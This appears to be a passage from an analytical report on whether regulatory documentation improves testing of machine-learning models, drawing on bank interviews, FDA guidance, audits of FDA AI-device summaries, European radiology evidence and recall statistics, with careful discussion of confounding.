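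Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it. Wang and colleagues asked the interviewees how their teams would respond if a model worked well on average but badly for some groups of people. A data scientist at a bank said the team would want to fix the model but the business would still want to use it, so the two sides would have to negotiate. In such a case, testing has already found the fault, and more documentation would help only if it gave someone the authority or evidence to insist on a repair.

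Both studies rely on what people told the researchers. Wang and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and events, mostly from large organisations, and could not inspect the companies' systems. Haakman and colleagues checked some statements against ING's internal guides, but those describe how the bank's processes should work. The interviews are good evidence that late, laborious documentation exists, but they are a weak basis for estimating how common it is.

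### Has paperwork displaced testing?

An IT manager at ING told Haakman and colleagues that people spend 70% of their time writing Word documents to show that their code complies with the rules. The figure is hard to believe as an average. It was one manager's remark rather than a record of working hours, and three other interviewees said that preparing data takes up most of a machine-learning project, which would leave less than half the time for documentation.

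ING also had gaps in its testing. Its checklist for evaluating models included automated software tests, but several projects did not run them systematically. Interviewees said the reason was that data scientists often had not learned to write such tests. Reducing paperwork would free some of their time but would not fix this lack of training.

FDA has concluded that manufacturers can keep fewer records for at least one kind of software, the kind they use to make devices or run their quality systems, such as a program that tracks staff training. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced a September 2025 version, advises companies to put the most effort into software whose failure could make a device unsafe, and no more effort into the rest than the risk justifies. Companies can use unscripted testing, in which testers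 explore the software without following detailed written steps, and can rely partly on the supplier's checks.

According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 version, FDA encourages companies to keep the logs that software produces automatically, instead of printing documents, taking screenshots or copying out results that the software has already stored. Companies should still record the software's intended use, its risks, what they tested, who tested it and what happened, so that an inspector can check the testing.

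Critics of paperwork can fairly cite FDA's guidance as a regulator's judgement that some validation records were not worth the effort, but it does not show that the records had displaced testing. FDA's stated reasons are that manufacturers wanted clearer expectations and a more flexible approach, and that matching effort to risk would direct quality work to where it matters most. FDA also repeats its older advice that testing alone is often not enough, because companies should prevent faults too. The guidance does not cover the software in the device itself, so a company whose model reads scans needs other advice on validating it.

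### Staff and costs at US banks

If banks had responded to regulation mainly with paperwork, they might have hired people to fill in forms instead of people who could build and criticise models. Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023), in *Bank Stress Testing, Human Capital Investment and Risk Management*, looked for evidence in online job adverts from 2010 to 2021, focusing on stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates whether large banks would have enough capital to survive a severe recession. For most of this period the Federal Reserve also judged the quality of each bank's risk management and could block its plans to pay dividends. Stress testing is a much stronger intervention than a documentation mandate because it combines outside review with a financial penalty.

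Banks posted about 12,000 adverts for risk-management jobs in 2010 and more than 70,000 in 2019. These jobs made up about 4% of all bank adverts in 2010. By the end of the decade, the share was over 12% at banks subject to stress tests and 8% at other banks. Many things changed after the financial crisis, so Schneider and colleagues also compared each bank's adverts across years. When a bank expected a test the following year, the share of its adverts that asked for stress-testing skills rose by 0.29 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average share. Banks also advertised more of these jobs after the Federal Reserve objected to their plans or demanded improvements.

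About 53% of stress-testing adverts asked for an advanced degree or quantitative skills such as programming, compared with 14% of all bank adverts. Banks that advertised more of these high-skilled jobs later had lower systematic risk, so investors could expect their shares to fall less when the whole market fell. The researchers found no such link for lower-skilled stress-testing jobs. This fits the view that regulation works better when it leads a company to employ people who can do the analysis, though the lower-skilled jobs in this study were not necessarily clerical.

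These results are only indirect evidence that the models improved. An advert shows whom a bank wanted to hire, but not whom it hired or what that person did. A bank can also lower its risk by making safer loans, without making its models more accurate. Schneider and colleagues argue that their estimate probably understates the benefit of hiring risk managers, because riskier banks would tend to seek more of them. But pressure from the Federal Reserve could have led a bank both to hire analysts and to cut its risk, in which case the new staff may not have caused the reduction.

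There are few reliable public figures on how many people validate models or how long validation takes. Schneider and colleagues cite a newspaper report that banks worldwide spent $29 billion on consultants in 2015, up from $16 billion in 2007. That total covers far more than model documentation, and an unknown share paid for testing and analysis. Consultants' estimates of compliance costs deserve even less weight, because consultants sell help with compliance. Official estimates, such as the US health department's forecast of the hours its model-card rule would take, don't measure the time actually spent.

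### What the hours contain

Even accurate totals would not show whether the time was wasted, because time recorded as documentation can include testing. Suppose two hospital software companies each spend 100 hours on a validation report. The first spends 60 hours testing its model on patients from a second hospital and 40 writing up the results. The second spends all 100 rewriting results it already had. A survey of compliance hours would show the same total for both companies, although only the first learned anything new about its model.

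ING's technical documents could have required new work or only a write-up of existing work. They had to describe the model's performance and the testing strategy, so a team that had not yet tested its model would have had to do so first. The 200-page report that the bank validator described to Wang and colleagues is closer to pure rewriting, since it explained work the team had already done. Such a report could still be useful if a reader without technical training spotted a problem in it, but the validator did not mention such a case.

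For the hours to count as a benefit, the testing must also be work that the company would otherwise have skipped. This may be true of large banks. In the published version of their study (2025), Schneider and colleagues suggest that these banks had too little reason to invest in risk-management staff because they were "too big to fail" and could expect a government rescue. If so, stress tests made them do analysis they would not have paid for on their own. By contrast, a start-up that must prove its model works before any hospital will buy it may already do most of the testing a regulator would ask for, so a larger share of its compliance time is likely to go to writing.

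The evidence that documentation burdens developers is stronger than the evidence that it replaces testing. Staff at regulated firms consistently describe documentation as slow, and often say they do it after the engineering is finished. But none of these studies recorded how many hours developers spent on testing before and after a mandate, so they can't show whether documentation replaced testing.

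## What the required documents contain

The FDA publishes a summary for nearly every AI device it authorises, and several teams have checked these summaries item by item for what a doctor or hospital would need to know. That is more than the law demands. The 510(k) regulation requires so little detail about performance tests that a manufacturer can legally leave out the size of its test set.

### What FDA's public summaries include

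*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered all 691 AI devices on FDA's list from September 1995 to July 2023. Three of the researchers wrote a codebook defining each item to look for. Six team members then read the devices' summaries, recorded which items they found and settled disagreements in meetings.

Manufacturers gave no study design in 47% of the summaries, no sample size in more than half, and no number of test sites in 82%. The reported sample sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160, with a median of 300. Sensitivity appeared in 24% of summaries, specificity in 22% and AUROC in 6%. Lin and colleagues also looked for calibration, but their article gives no figure for it. Separate results for groups of patients, such as men and women, appeared in 9% of summaries.

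Manufacturers did not always give the results of the tests they mentioned. In one example from Lin and colleagues, Siemens reported that the features of a family of hospital scanners had met predetermined acceptance criteria. A hospital reading this would know that the scanners passed, but not what the pass mark was. CorticoMetrics gave more detail, explaining that it had compared its brain-imaging software's output with images labelled by experts and checked whether repeat scans gave consistent results.

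*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had reported a clinical performance study for 505 (56%) of the 903 devices on FDA's list by the end of August 2024. For another 218 (24%), the manufacturer stated that it had not done one, and for the remaining 180 the summary did not make clear whether one had been done. Some of these gaps are harmless, since software that only organises a radiologist's list of scans, for example, may not need a clinical study.

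About half of the 505 summaries that described a study did not make its design clear. The rest described 193 retrospective studies, which used existing records, 41 prospective studies, which researchers planned before collecting the data, and 12 randomised trials. Most of the manufacturers' reported accuracy scores were above 0.80. But a few devices had a high AUROC and very low sensitivity or specificity, a problem that the AUROC alone would not reveal. This can happen because AUROC measures ranking across every possible alarm threshold, while a hospital uses the device at one threshold.

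These percentages depend heavily on what the coders counted. Lin and colleagues could determine whether the data were retrospective or prospective for 305 of 691 devices. Windecker and colleagues could determine this for only 246 of 903, although the two lists must overlap a great deal. One reason for the difference is that Windecker and colleagues recorded this only for clinical performance studies. Differences between two audits are therefore a poor guide to whether reporting has improved.

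A language model can apply the same definitions to every summary. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to code 1,227 summaries of devices authorised between 1995 and July 2025. People also coded 78 of the summaries. The model's codes matched theirs about 90% of the time on whether a study was prospective and whether it covered more than one site, and 81% of the time on whether there was any clinical testing.

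By this coding, 54% of summaries mentioned clinical testing, close to the 56% that Windecker and colleagues found by hand. The share with a prospective study stayed around 10% throughout the period, but the share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. This is the most encouraging trend in the audits, because a developer that tests at several hospitals has a better chance of noticing that its model works at only some of them. Part of the rise could come from manufacturers mentioning tests they would once have left out.

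Manufacturers are much more thorough about reporting what the regulation specifically requires than what it leaves optional. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024. A 510(k) summary must name a predicate, the older device used for comparison, and 155 of the 159 devices that took the 510(k) route had an identifiable one. The regulation does not require sensitivity and specificity, and only 49 of the 168 summaries (29%) included both. Some of the others had no sensitivity to report, since software that helps staff take clearer images does not detect a disease. Even so, the difference suggests that FDA could get more accuracy figures published by making them compulsory.

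The 2024 summaries also contained little about how models would change after launch. Only 28 of the 168 mentioned a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer asks FDA to approve specified updates in advance. These plans could reduce the problem of outdated files, because a company with an approved plan has less reason to put off retraining. FDA issued its guidance on the plans only in 2024, so manufacturers may not have had time to adopt them.

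### Trials and patient outcomes

A model can score well on stored scans without helping patients live longer or recover better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers used software to collect trial registration numbers from FDA's summary pages and checked the matches by hand. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names alongside terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

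Thirty-four devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered trial. Twelve of these had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit in 28 trials, and a feature of the hospital's work, such as efficiency, in three. In the other three, it was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

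The paper's title overstates what its method can show. The search could miss a trial if its registration number was not on the FDA page, which is likely for trials that began after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they acknowledge that manufacturers may have done other studies privately. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 devices with prospective or randomised studies by August 2024, well above the 34 devices with registered trials. Three is therefore a minimum, but even if the true number were ten times higher, only about 2% of devices would have been through a trial of this kind.

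Abulibdeh and colleagues examined only AI devices, so their count cannot show whether manufacturers test AI devices less thoroughly than other devices that reach the market by the same route.

### Reporting before and after 2021

In 2021 the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, which developers do not have to follow. The principles address topics including software engineering, representative data, how well clinicians and software perform together, and monitoring after launch.

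Researchers later scored 1,012 public summaries for devices that FDA had reviewed between 1970 and December 2024, using a 17-category scale of how much each summary disclosed about the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Scores were 0.88 points higher after the principles came out (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, but it amounts to less than one extra category per summary.

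Lin and colleagues also compared devices from before 2021 with later ones, and found that some kinds of reporting had become less common:

| Information available | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Results for separate groups of patients | 3% | 19% |
| Whether data were retrospective or prospective | 39% | 52% |
| Measures of how well the device works | 24% | 36% |
| Test data published online | 2% | 28% |
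| Results of a safety assessment | 37% | 13% |
| A related peer-reviewed paper | 44% | 32% |

Reporting on race also seems to have improved. Almarie and colleagues found patients' race or ethnicity reported in 15.5% of the 2024 summaries, compared with 3.6% in an earlier audit of devices from 1995 to 2023. Different people coded the two sets, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the principles caused the change in reporting. The kinds of product on the market also changed. The safety assessments that Lin and colleagues describe include tests of electrical safety and of materials that touch the patient. If more of the later products were software with no hardware, fewer would need these tests, and reporting of safety assessments would fall even if companies were just as careful. The number of related papers may have fallen because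 researchers had had less time to publish on the newer devices.

The earlier period also covers several decades. If manufacturers had added a little more detail each year since the 1990s, the later summaries would score higher on average even without the principles. Manufacturers were also under other pressures in 2021, when FDA published an action plan for AI software in which it promised work on transparency. And some devices authorised soon after the principles were published must already have been under review by then, since FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise the devices in the 2024 audit.

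A better study would check whether reporting began to improve faster after 2021, and whether summaries for similar devices without AI improved at the same time. If only the AI summaries improved faster, the principles would be a more plausible cause. Even then, the study would only show a change in what companies publish, and a company can add a paragraph about its test patients without changing the test or the model.

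The small improvement is also only weak evidence against binding rules, because the principles were mostly about how to build and monitor models, and FDA did not change the regulation on what a 510(k) summary must contain.

### Published evidence on European products

European regulators don't publish a summary of tests for most diagnostic software, so researchers there have mostly looked for journal articles. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) covered 100 AI products for radiology that carried the CE mark by April 2020. The researchers searched PubMed for product and company names, read the companies' websites and asked the companies for papers. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 products. The other 36 had 237 papers, about half of which had no funding or authors from the company.

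Van Leeuwen and colleagues sorted the papers into six levels:

1. The software is technically feasible or could be useful in a clinic.
2. It is accurate when tested on its own.
3. It improves or changes doctors' diagnoses.
4. It changes how doctors treat patients.
5. It improves patients' health.
6. Its benefits to society justify its cost.

About 65% of the papers tested accuracy at level 2, and only 18 products had any evidence at level 3 or above. Van Leeuwen and colleagues do not think every product needs evidence at the higher levels. They argue that accuracy may be enough for software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take, and that a large clinical trial may only make such a product more expensive.

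The gap in published evidence had narrowed by March 2023. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in an update also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 products. The share of products with evidence at level 3 or above had risen from 18% to 31%. But the newer papers were no more likely to be written independently of the company (45%, down from 49%) or to have a prospective design (16%, down from 19%). Both falls were small enough to be due to chance.

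The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation took effect between the two counts, in May 2021, but the increase is not good evidence that the regulation worked. A product's list of papers normally grows over time, whatever the law requires. Among the 85 products in both studies, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%, but by the second count these products had been on sale for almost three more years. To isolate the regulation's effect, researchers would have to compare products at the same age, for example two years after launch, under the old and new rules.

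European law requires companies to submit clinical evidence for the CE mark, not to publish journal articles. That evidence is confidential, so a product without a paper may still have a substantial technical file. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) looked for public information from the makers of 14 radiology products in risk class IIb, the second-highest class. They searched company websites, open-access papers with an author from the company, and EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. They then answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information and half a point for partial.

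The median product scored 29% of the available points, with a range of 6% to 61%. Companies described the input and output of all 14 products and published performance results for ten. They published the source of the training data for only five, and the possible harm from wrong predictions for only one. Fehr and colleagues found nothing about how any company monitored its product for bias. EUDAMED listed only four of the products and had no information on how their makers had designed or tested them.

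The exact scores are less reliable than the general picture. One author did all the scoring, and the team spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website. Every question had equal weight, so information about compliance with privacy law counted as much as information about accuracy. But products without an open-access paper scored lowest. This suggests that what the public knows about testing in Europe comes mainly from papers that companies chose to publish, and very little from the documents the law requires.

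### Does a thin summary mean thin testing?

Manufacturers can fairly reply to the American audits that FDA reviewers see far more than the public does. The public summaries that Li and colleagues studied averaged 11 pages, and they say the full submission is often hundreds of pages long. According to FDA's Petrick and colleagues, submissions for imaging software can include the model's structure, how the developer trained and tuned it, and its accuracy by age, sex, race, scanner and type of disease. They accept that the public summaries may lack information that some readers need. If a summary has no results for separate groups of patients, the manufacturer may not have tested those groups separately, or it may have given the results only to FDA.

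Lin and colleagues respond that they expect the summaries to contain most of the data on safety and effectiveness, but they did not see the full submissions and so could not confirm this. Their expectation also fits poorly with a regulation that requires only a brief discussion of the tests.

For 218 devices, manufacturers stated that they had done no clinical study, rather than leaving the information out, but they may still have tested the software. FDA uses "clinical" narrowly, and Petrick and colleagues class standalone testing as nonclinical. A manufacturer could therefore test its software on thousands of stored scans and still truthfully write that it had done no clinical study. Such a test can measure discrimination well, although it doesn't show how doctors will use the results.

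The audits therefore cannot show how well companies tested their models. They are better evidence about whether buyers can use the documents to choose between products, because most buyers see only the public part. If a hospital picked two of the 168 devices from 2024 at random, there would be only about an 8% chance that both summaries included sensitivity and specificity. The chance may be higher for competing products, since they perform similar tasks. A hospital can also ask the manufacturer for more data or test the product itself. But the published summaries alone rarely allow a comparison, so they put little pressure on manufacturers to improve their models.

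To find out whether devices with thin summaries were tested thoroughly, researchers would need to compare the summaries with the full submissions. They could draw a random sample of devices and code both documents with the same codebook. Lin and colleagues found no results for separate groups of patients in 631 of the 691 summaries. If 20% of a sample of those 631 devices had such results in their full submissions, the true share among all 691 devices would be about 27%, compared with the 9% visible to the public. If the figure were 80%, the true share would be about 82%, and the main problem would be secrecy.

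The full submissions could also help show whether FDA's review changes models, particularly if researchers could read them alongside the reviewers' letters to the manufacturer. Researchers could count how often a reviewer objected to a test, and how often the manufacturer then ran a new one, changed the software or only rewrote the text. None of the audits of public summaries could measure this.

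Researchers can request the submissions under US freedom of information law, but they may not get everything they need. According to FDA's *CDRH FOIA*, the agency removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before it releases a file, and it lets the manufacturer argue for further cuts. FDA could avoid this by doing the comparison itself and publishing only the totals, or by letting outside researchers read the files under a confidentiality agreement. A European comparison would be harder to organise, because the files are spread among manufacturers and the private organisations that certify their products.

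A fixed format for the public summary would also make gaps easier to interpret. If a summary omits the number of test sites, a reader cannot tell whether the manufacturer tested at one hospital or tested at ten and did not report it. Requiring every manufacturer to state the number would remove that doubt. The model card in FDA's draft guidance moves toward a fixed format, but the guidance would not be binding.

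## Recalls and adverse events among authorised medical devices

If a sparse public summary indicates poor testing, devices with sparse summaries should cause more problems after they go on sale. Several teams have looked for this pattern in FDA's recall records. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, explain that manufacturers normally start recalls themselves and that FDA rarely orders one. A recall can mean correcting a device on site, so many recalled products stay in use.

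Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked all 950 AI devices on FDA's November 2024 list for recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once. There were 182 recall events, counting a recall of several devices once for each device, and 79 of the events (43%) occurred within a year of clearance. Manufacturers attributed 109 events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to functions that failed or ran late.

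Lee and colleagues also checked whether each device's public summary reported any clinical validation. Devices whose summaries reported none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether FDA had cleared the device before 2020. Because recalls are uncommon, this means they were roughly 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical trials was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls."

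The study can't support that causal claim, because it compared devices that differ in many ways besides validation. Even at face value, the figures don't suggest that prospective trials prevent more recalls than cheaper tests on existing data. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls each if their makers had reported a prospective trial, 1.9 if they had reported a test on existing data, and 3.4 if they had reported neither.

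### A worked example of confounding

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. This dataset separates manufacturers that said they had done no clinical study from those that left the matter unclear:

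| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Manufacturer stated there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Of the 903 devices, 239 combine software with hardware, such as a scanner with an AI feature, and 664 are standalone software. Manufacturers recalled 29 of the devices with hardware (12.1%) and 14 of the standalone programs (2.1%). This difference may help explain why devices without a reported study appeared about three times as likely to be faulty.

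Devices can be recalled for hardware problems unrelated to the model. Lin and colleagues collected recalls for a probe handle that might crack, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and scanner noise that could damage hearing. A clinical study of the AI would be unlikely to reveal any of these problems.

Suppose that clinical studies have no effect on recalls, but that 10% of devices with a study contain hardware, compared with 50% of devices without one. If 12.1% of hardware devices and 2.1% of standalone programs are recalled, the overall recall rate is 3.1% for devices with a study and 7.1% for those without. Devices without a study would then look more than twice as risky because more of them contain hardware. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here hardware, is linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome. The 10% and 50% are invented, since Ren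 and colleagues don't report the real shares.

They did adjust for hardware, along with more than 30 other characteristics. They report hazard ratios, which compare how quickly manufacturers recall two groups of devices; a ratio of 2 means recalls come at twice the rate. The ratio for devices with hardware was 4.45, with a 95% credible interval of 1.92 to 10.66. The ratio for devices with unclear information about clinical studies was only 1.39, while the ratio between the unadjusted recall rates was about 2.8.

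The adjusted gap also shrank for manufacturers that said they had done no study. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if its maker had done no study, and 3.7% if its maker had reported one. Those figures imply a hazard ratio of roughly 1.3.

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. Adjusting for medical specialty does not solve the problem, because radiology includes both scanners and standalone programs. If the two groups without a reported study in Ren and colleagues' data are combined, as Lee and colleagues combined them, the unadjusted odds ratio is 3.1, close to their 2.8. The two studies cover mostly the same devices, so they should not count as independent findings.

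### How strong is the remaining link?

For devices with unclear information, the 95% credible interval is 0.84 to 3.52, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. The ratio could therefore be slightly below 1, which would mean fewer recalls, or above 3.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless counted this as evidence of higher risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. That threshold allows up to a one-in-five chance that the true association runs the other way. A more conventional rule would require the whole 95% interval to lie above 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 97.5%.

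Eleven characteristics met the 80% threshold in one direction or the other. Only two had a 95% interval that excluded 1: containing hardware, and having a safety notice in Europe but no report in the FDA's adverse-event database. With so many characteristics, some would probably reach 80% by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by using a method that pulls weak associations towards zero, but 43 recalls are still very few for so many characteristics.

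The abstract makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In it, Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall" and give the interval, but they leave out the 80% threshold and the result for hardware, which was the largest association in the study.

However, the researchers may have adjusted for too much. They also adjusted for adverse-event reports and for safety notices, in which manufacturers tell European customers about a fault and how they will correct it. If a lack of testing leads to faults, and faults lead first to notices and then to recalls, adjusting for the notices removes part of the effect of testing. The researchers counted notices published at any time up to August 2024, so some may have come after the recall. The true ratio could therefore be higher than 1.39, but the study can't show by how much.

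Confounding can also make testing look harmful. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed about 28,500 devices of all kinds that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. High-risk devices, which generally need a clinical trial before approval, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of devices that took the 510(k) route. The trials are very unlikely to have caused the faults. A pacemaker can do more harm than a powered wheelchair, and manufacturers and the FDA monitor high-risk devices more closely after approval.

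Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026), in *PROACTIVE-AI*, trained a model to predict which AI devices manufacturers would recall. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96, and its most influential input was the number of patients in clinical trials. This much more impressive result needs even more caution because the records of recalled devices came from a different dataset from the rest, with a different layout. The researchers then used a language model to fill in missing values, mostly for the recalled devices. The recall model may have learned partly to tell the two datasets apart, which would not help it predict future recalls.

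### Are AI devices recalled less often than others?

Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 AI devices in their study (5.8%) and that 36 devices (5.2%) had at least one adverse-event report. They describe both rates as lower than those of other 510(k) devices, but they relied on earlier studies for that comparison, several of which covered surgical or implanted devices. They did not compare AI devices with similar products over the same period.

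Dubin and colleagues provide a broader comparison. So does *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), which also gives a recall rate for 510(k) devices in general.

| Devices | Number | Share recalled | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorised by July 2023 | 691 | 5.8% | To November 2024 |
| AI devices authorised by August 2024 | 903 | 4.8% | To August 2024 |
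| AI devices on FDA's list in November 2024 | 950 | 6.3% | To November 2024 |
| All 510(k) devices cleared 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 10.7% | 2 to 12 years |
| All 510(k) devices cleared 2008–2023 | 48,376 | 11.1% | Median 9.6 years |

AI devices seem to have about half the usual recall rate, but most of them are new, so their manufacturers have had less time to recall them. Lee and colleagues allowed for this and estimated that 8.2% of AI devices are recalled within five years. Dubin and colleagues estimated that 12.6% of 510(k) devices are recalled within nine years, or about 7% within five if recalls come at a steady rate. On this rough calculation, AI devices are recalled no less often than 510(k) devices in general.

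The mix of products also affects the comparison. Nearly three-quarters of the AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied were standalone software. Those with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, slightly above that of 510(k) devices in general, even though many had been on sale for less time. However, most AI devices are for radiology, and Dubin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 16.1% of radiology devices, the highest share of any large specialty. A fair comparison would match AI devices with other radiology products of the same age and type.

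An AI device's risk of recall is small in every year but highest in the first. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that.

Lee and colleagues, citing Dubin and colleagues, say that the share of recalls in the first year was about double that for all 510(k) devices. This comparison is less secure because Dubin and colleagues give no first-year share in their text and followed devices for up to 12 years. Longer follow-up picks up more late recalls, which lowers the share that come early. Lee and colleagues' 43% is also a share of recall events rather than devices, so a single product with many early recalls can raise it considerably. In Lin and colleagues' data, one device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls.

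Early recalls could mean that companies missed faults that longer testing before sale would have found, as Lee and colleagues suspect. They could also mean that companies and hospitals watch new products more closely. The dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Faults that recalls miss

Recall records show visible breakdowns more reliably than they show poor predictions. Lin and colleagues give one example recall for each of the 40 devices. Many involve ordinary software faults, such as flipped images, lost data or a system that opened another patient's scan. Only one clearly describes software with low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment. Another recall was for insufficient documentation of quality procedures.

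The official causes don't show how many recalls involved the model itself. Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers attributed 68 of 162 AI recalls (42%) to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. But "software design" can cover both a badly trained model and a button that doesn't work. Manufacturers were still investigating the cause of another 37 recalls.

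Researchers using different records can also reach very different conclusions about why devices are recalled. Ren and colleagues say that problems with how people used the devices most often triggered recalls. Their evidence is that 12 of the 43 recalled devices had a usage problem somewhere in their adverse-event reports or safety notices, but those devices could have been recalled for something else. In Chen and colleagues' data, manufacturers gave user error as the cause of only two of the 162 recalls.

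Manufacturers must tell FDA about any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counted 943 of these adverse-event reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

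Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products were unsafe. The FDA's database doesn't show how often people use a device, so a widely used device can collect many reports even if it rarely fails. Some manufacturers may also report more diligently than others. Many complaints about the glucose monitor involved user error, such as using expired test strips. Two reports about it were classed as deaths, but in one the caller confirmed that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing suggested that the device was involved.

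None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional. Without such details, a manufacturer may be unable to find out what went wrong, and would struggle to notice that a model fails mainly in one kind of hospital.

Poor calibration may never lead to an adverse event report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overestimates the group's risk, but no single result looks like a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% risk still has a one-in-five chance of being healthy. Someone would have to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients to notice the error. Similarly, doctors who find an AI tool useless may ignore it, and they have little reason to tell the FDA.

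Companies can also fix faults without a recall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. For example, a company that discovers its model misses tumours in older patients might retrain it and release the new version as a routine update. Updating standalone software is much easier than updating a scanner, which may explain part of the difference in their recall rates. Even a dangerous product can leave the market without a recall. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a sterilisation implant that Bayer withdrew voluntarily after serious safety concerns.

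Finally, recalls depend on who is looking for faults. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly listed companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But large listed companies also make many of the scanners and other machines that combine software with hardware. Their products are likely to be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, and the companies may have more staff to trace complaints and file recalls. A small company may have no recalls because its model is better, or because it has few customers and nobody is checking for faults.

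### Testing or reporting?

Lee and colleagues' odds ratio combines whether a company did a clinical study with whether it mentioned one in the public summary, and only the mention is documentation.

Ren and colleagues' three groups come closer to separating the two, but the group with unclear information is hard to interpret because some of those manufacturers may have done a study without mentioning it. Suppose that reporting has no effect, and that the recall rate is 2.6% for every device with a study and 7.8% for every device without one. The unclear group's rate of 7.2% would then mean that almost nine in ten of its devices had no study, which is plausible. But if half of them had one, the group's rate should have been about 5.2%. The difference would then have to come from something else, such as hardware, careless management, or chance, since the group had only 13 recalls.

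Researchers would have to compare companies that did similar studies but differed in whether they published them to isolate the effect of reporting. Even then, better-run companies might be more likely both to publish and to avoid faults. And because FDA reviewed nearly all of these devices before sale, the comparison would not measure the effect of FDA's documentation requirements as a whole.

Recalls are also too rare to settle the question soon. Comparing only standalone software would remove most of the confounding by hardware, but manufacturers recalled only about 2% of those devices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recall rate from 2% to 4%, researchers would need more than 1,100 devices in each group. Ren and colleagues had 664 standalone programs in total. The FDA had authorised only 1,357 AI devices of any kind by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices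 cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

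## How authorised medical models perform in independent tests and in clinics

Recalls rarely reveal that a model makes poor predictions. Researchers can check its predictions more directly by running an authorised product on patients whose diagnosis they already know, or by comparing clinics that use it with clinics that don't. The longest record comes from breast cancer screening, where US clinics have used detection software since the late 1990s.

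### Mammography software in routine screening

The ImageChecker M1000 marked suspicious areas on a mammogram so that a radiologist who had already read it once could look again. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record shows that the agency approved the device in June 1998 through premarket approval, its most demanding route. In early results, radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers without the device and almost 88 with it, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*.

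Few clinics used such software until 2002, when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for it. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

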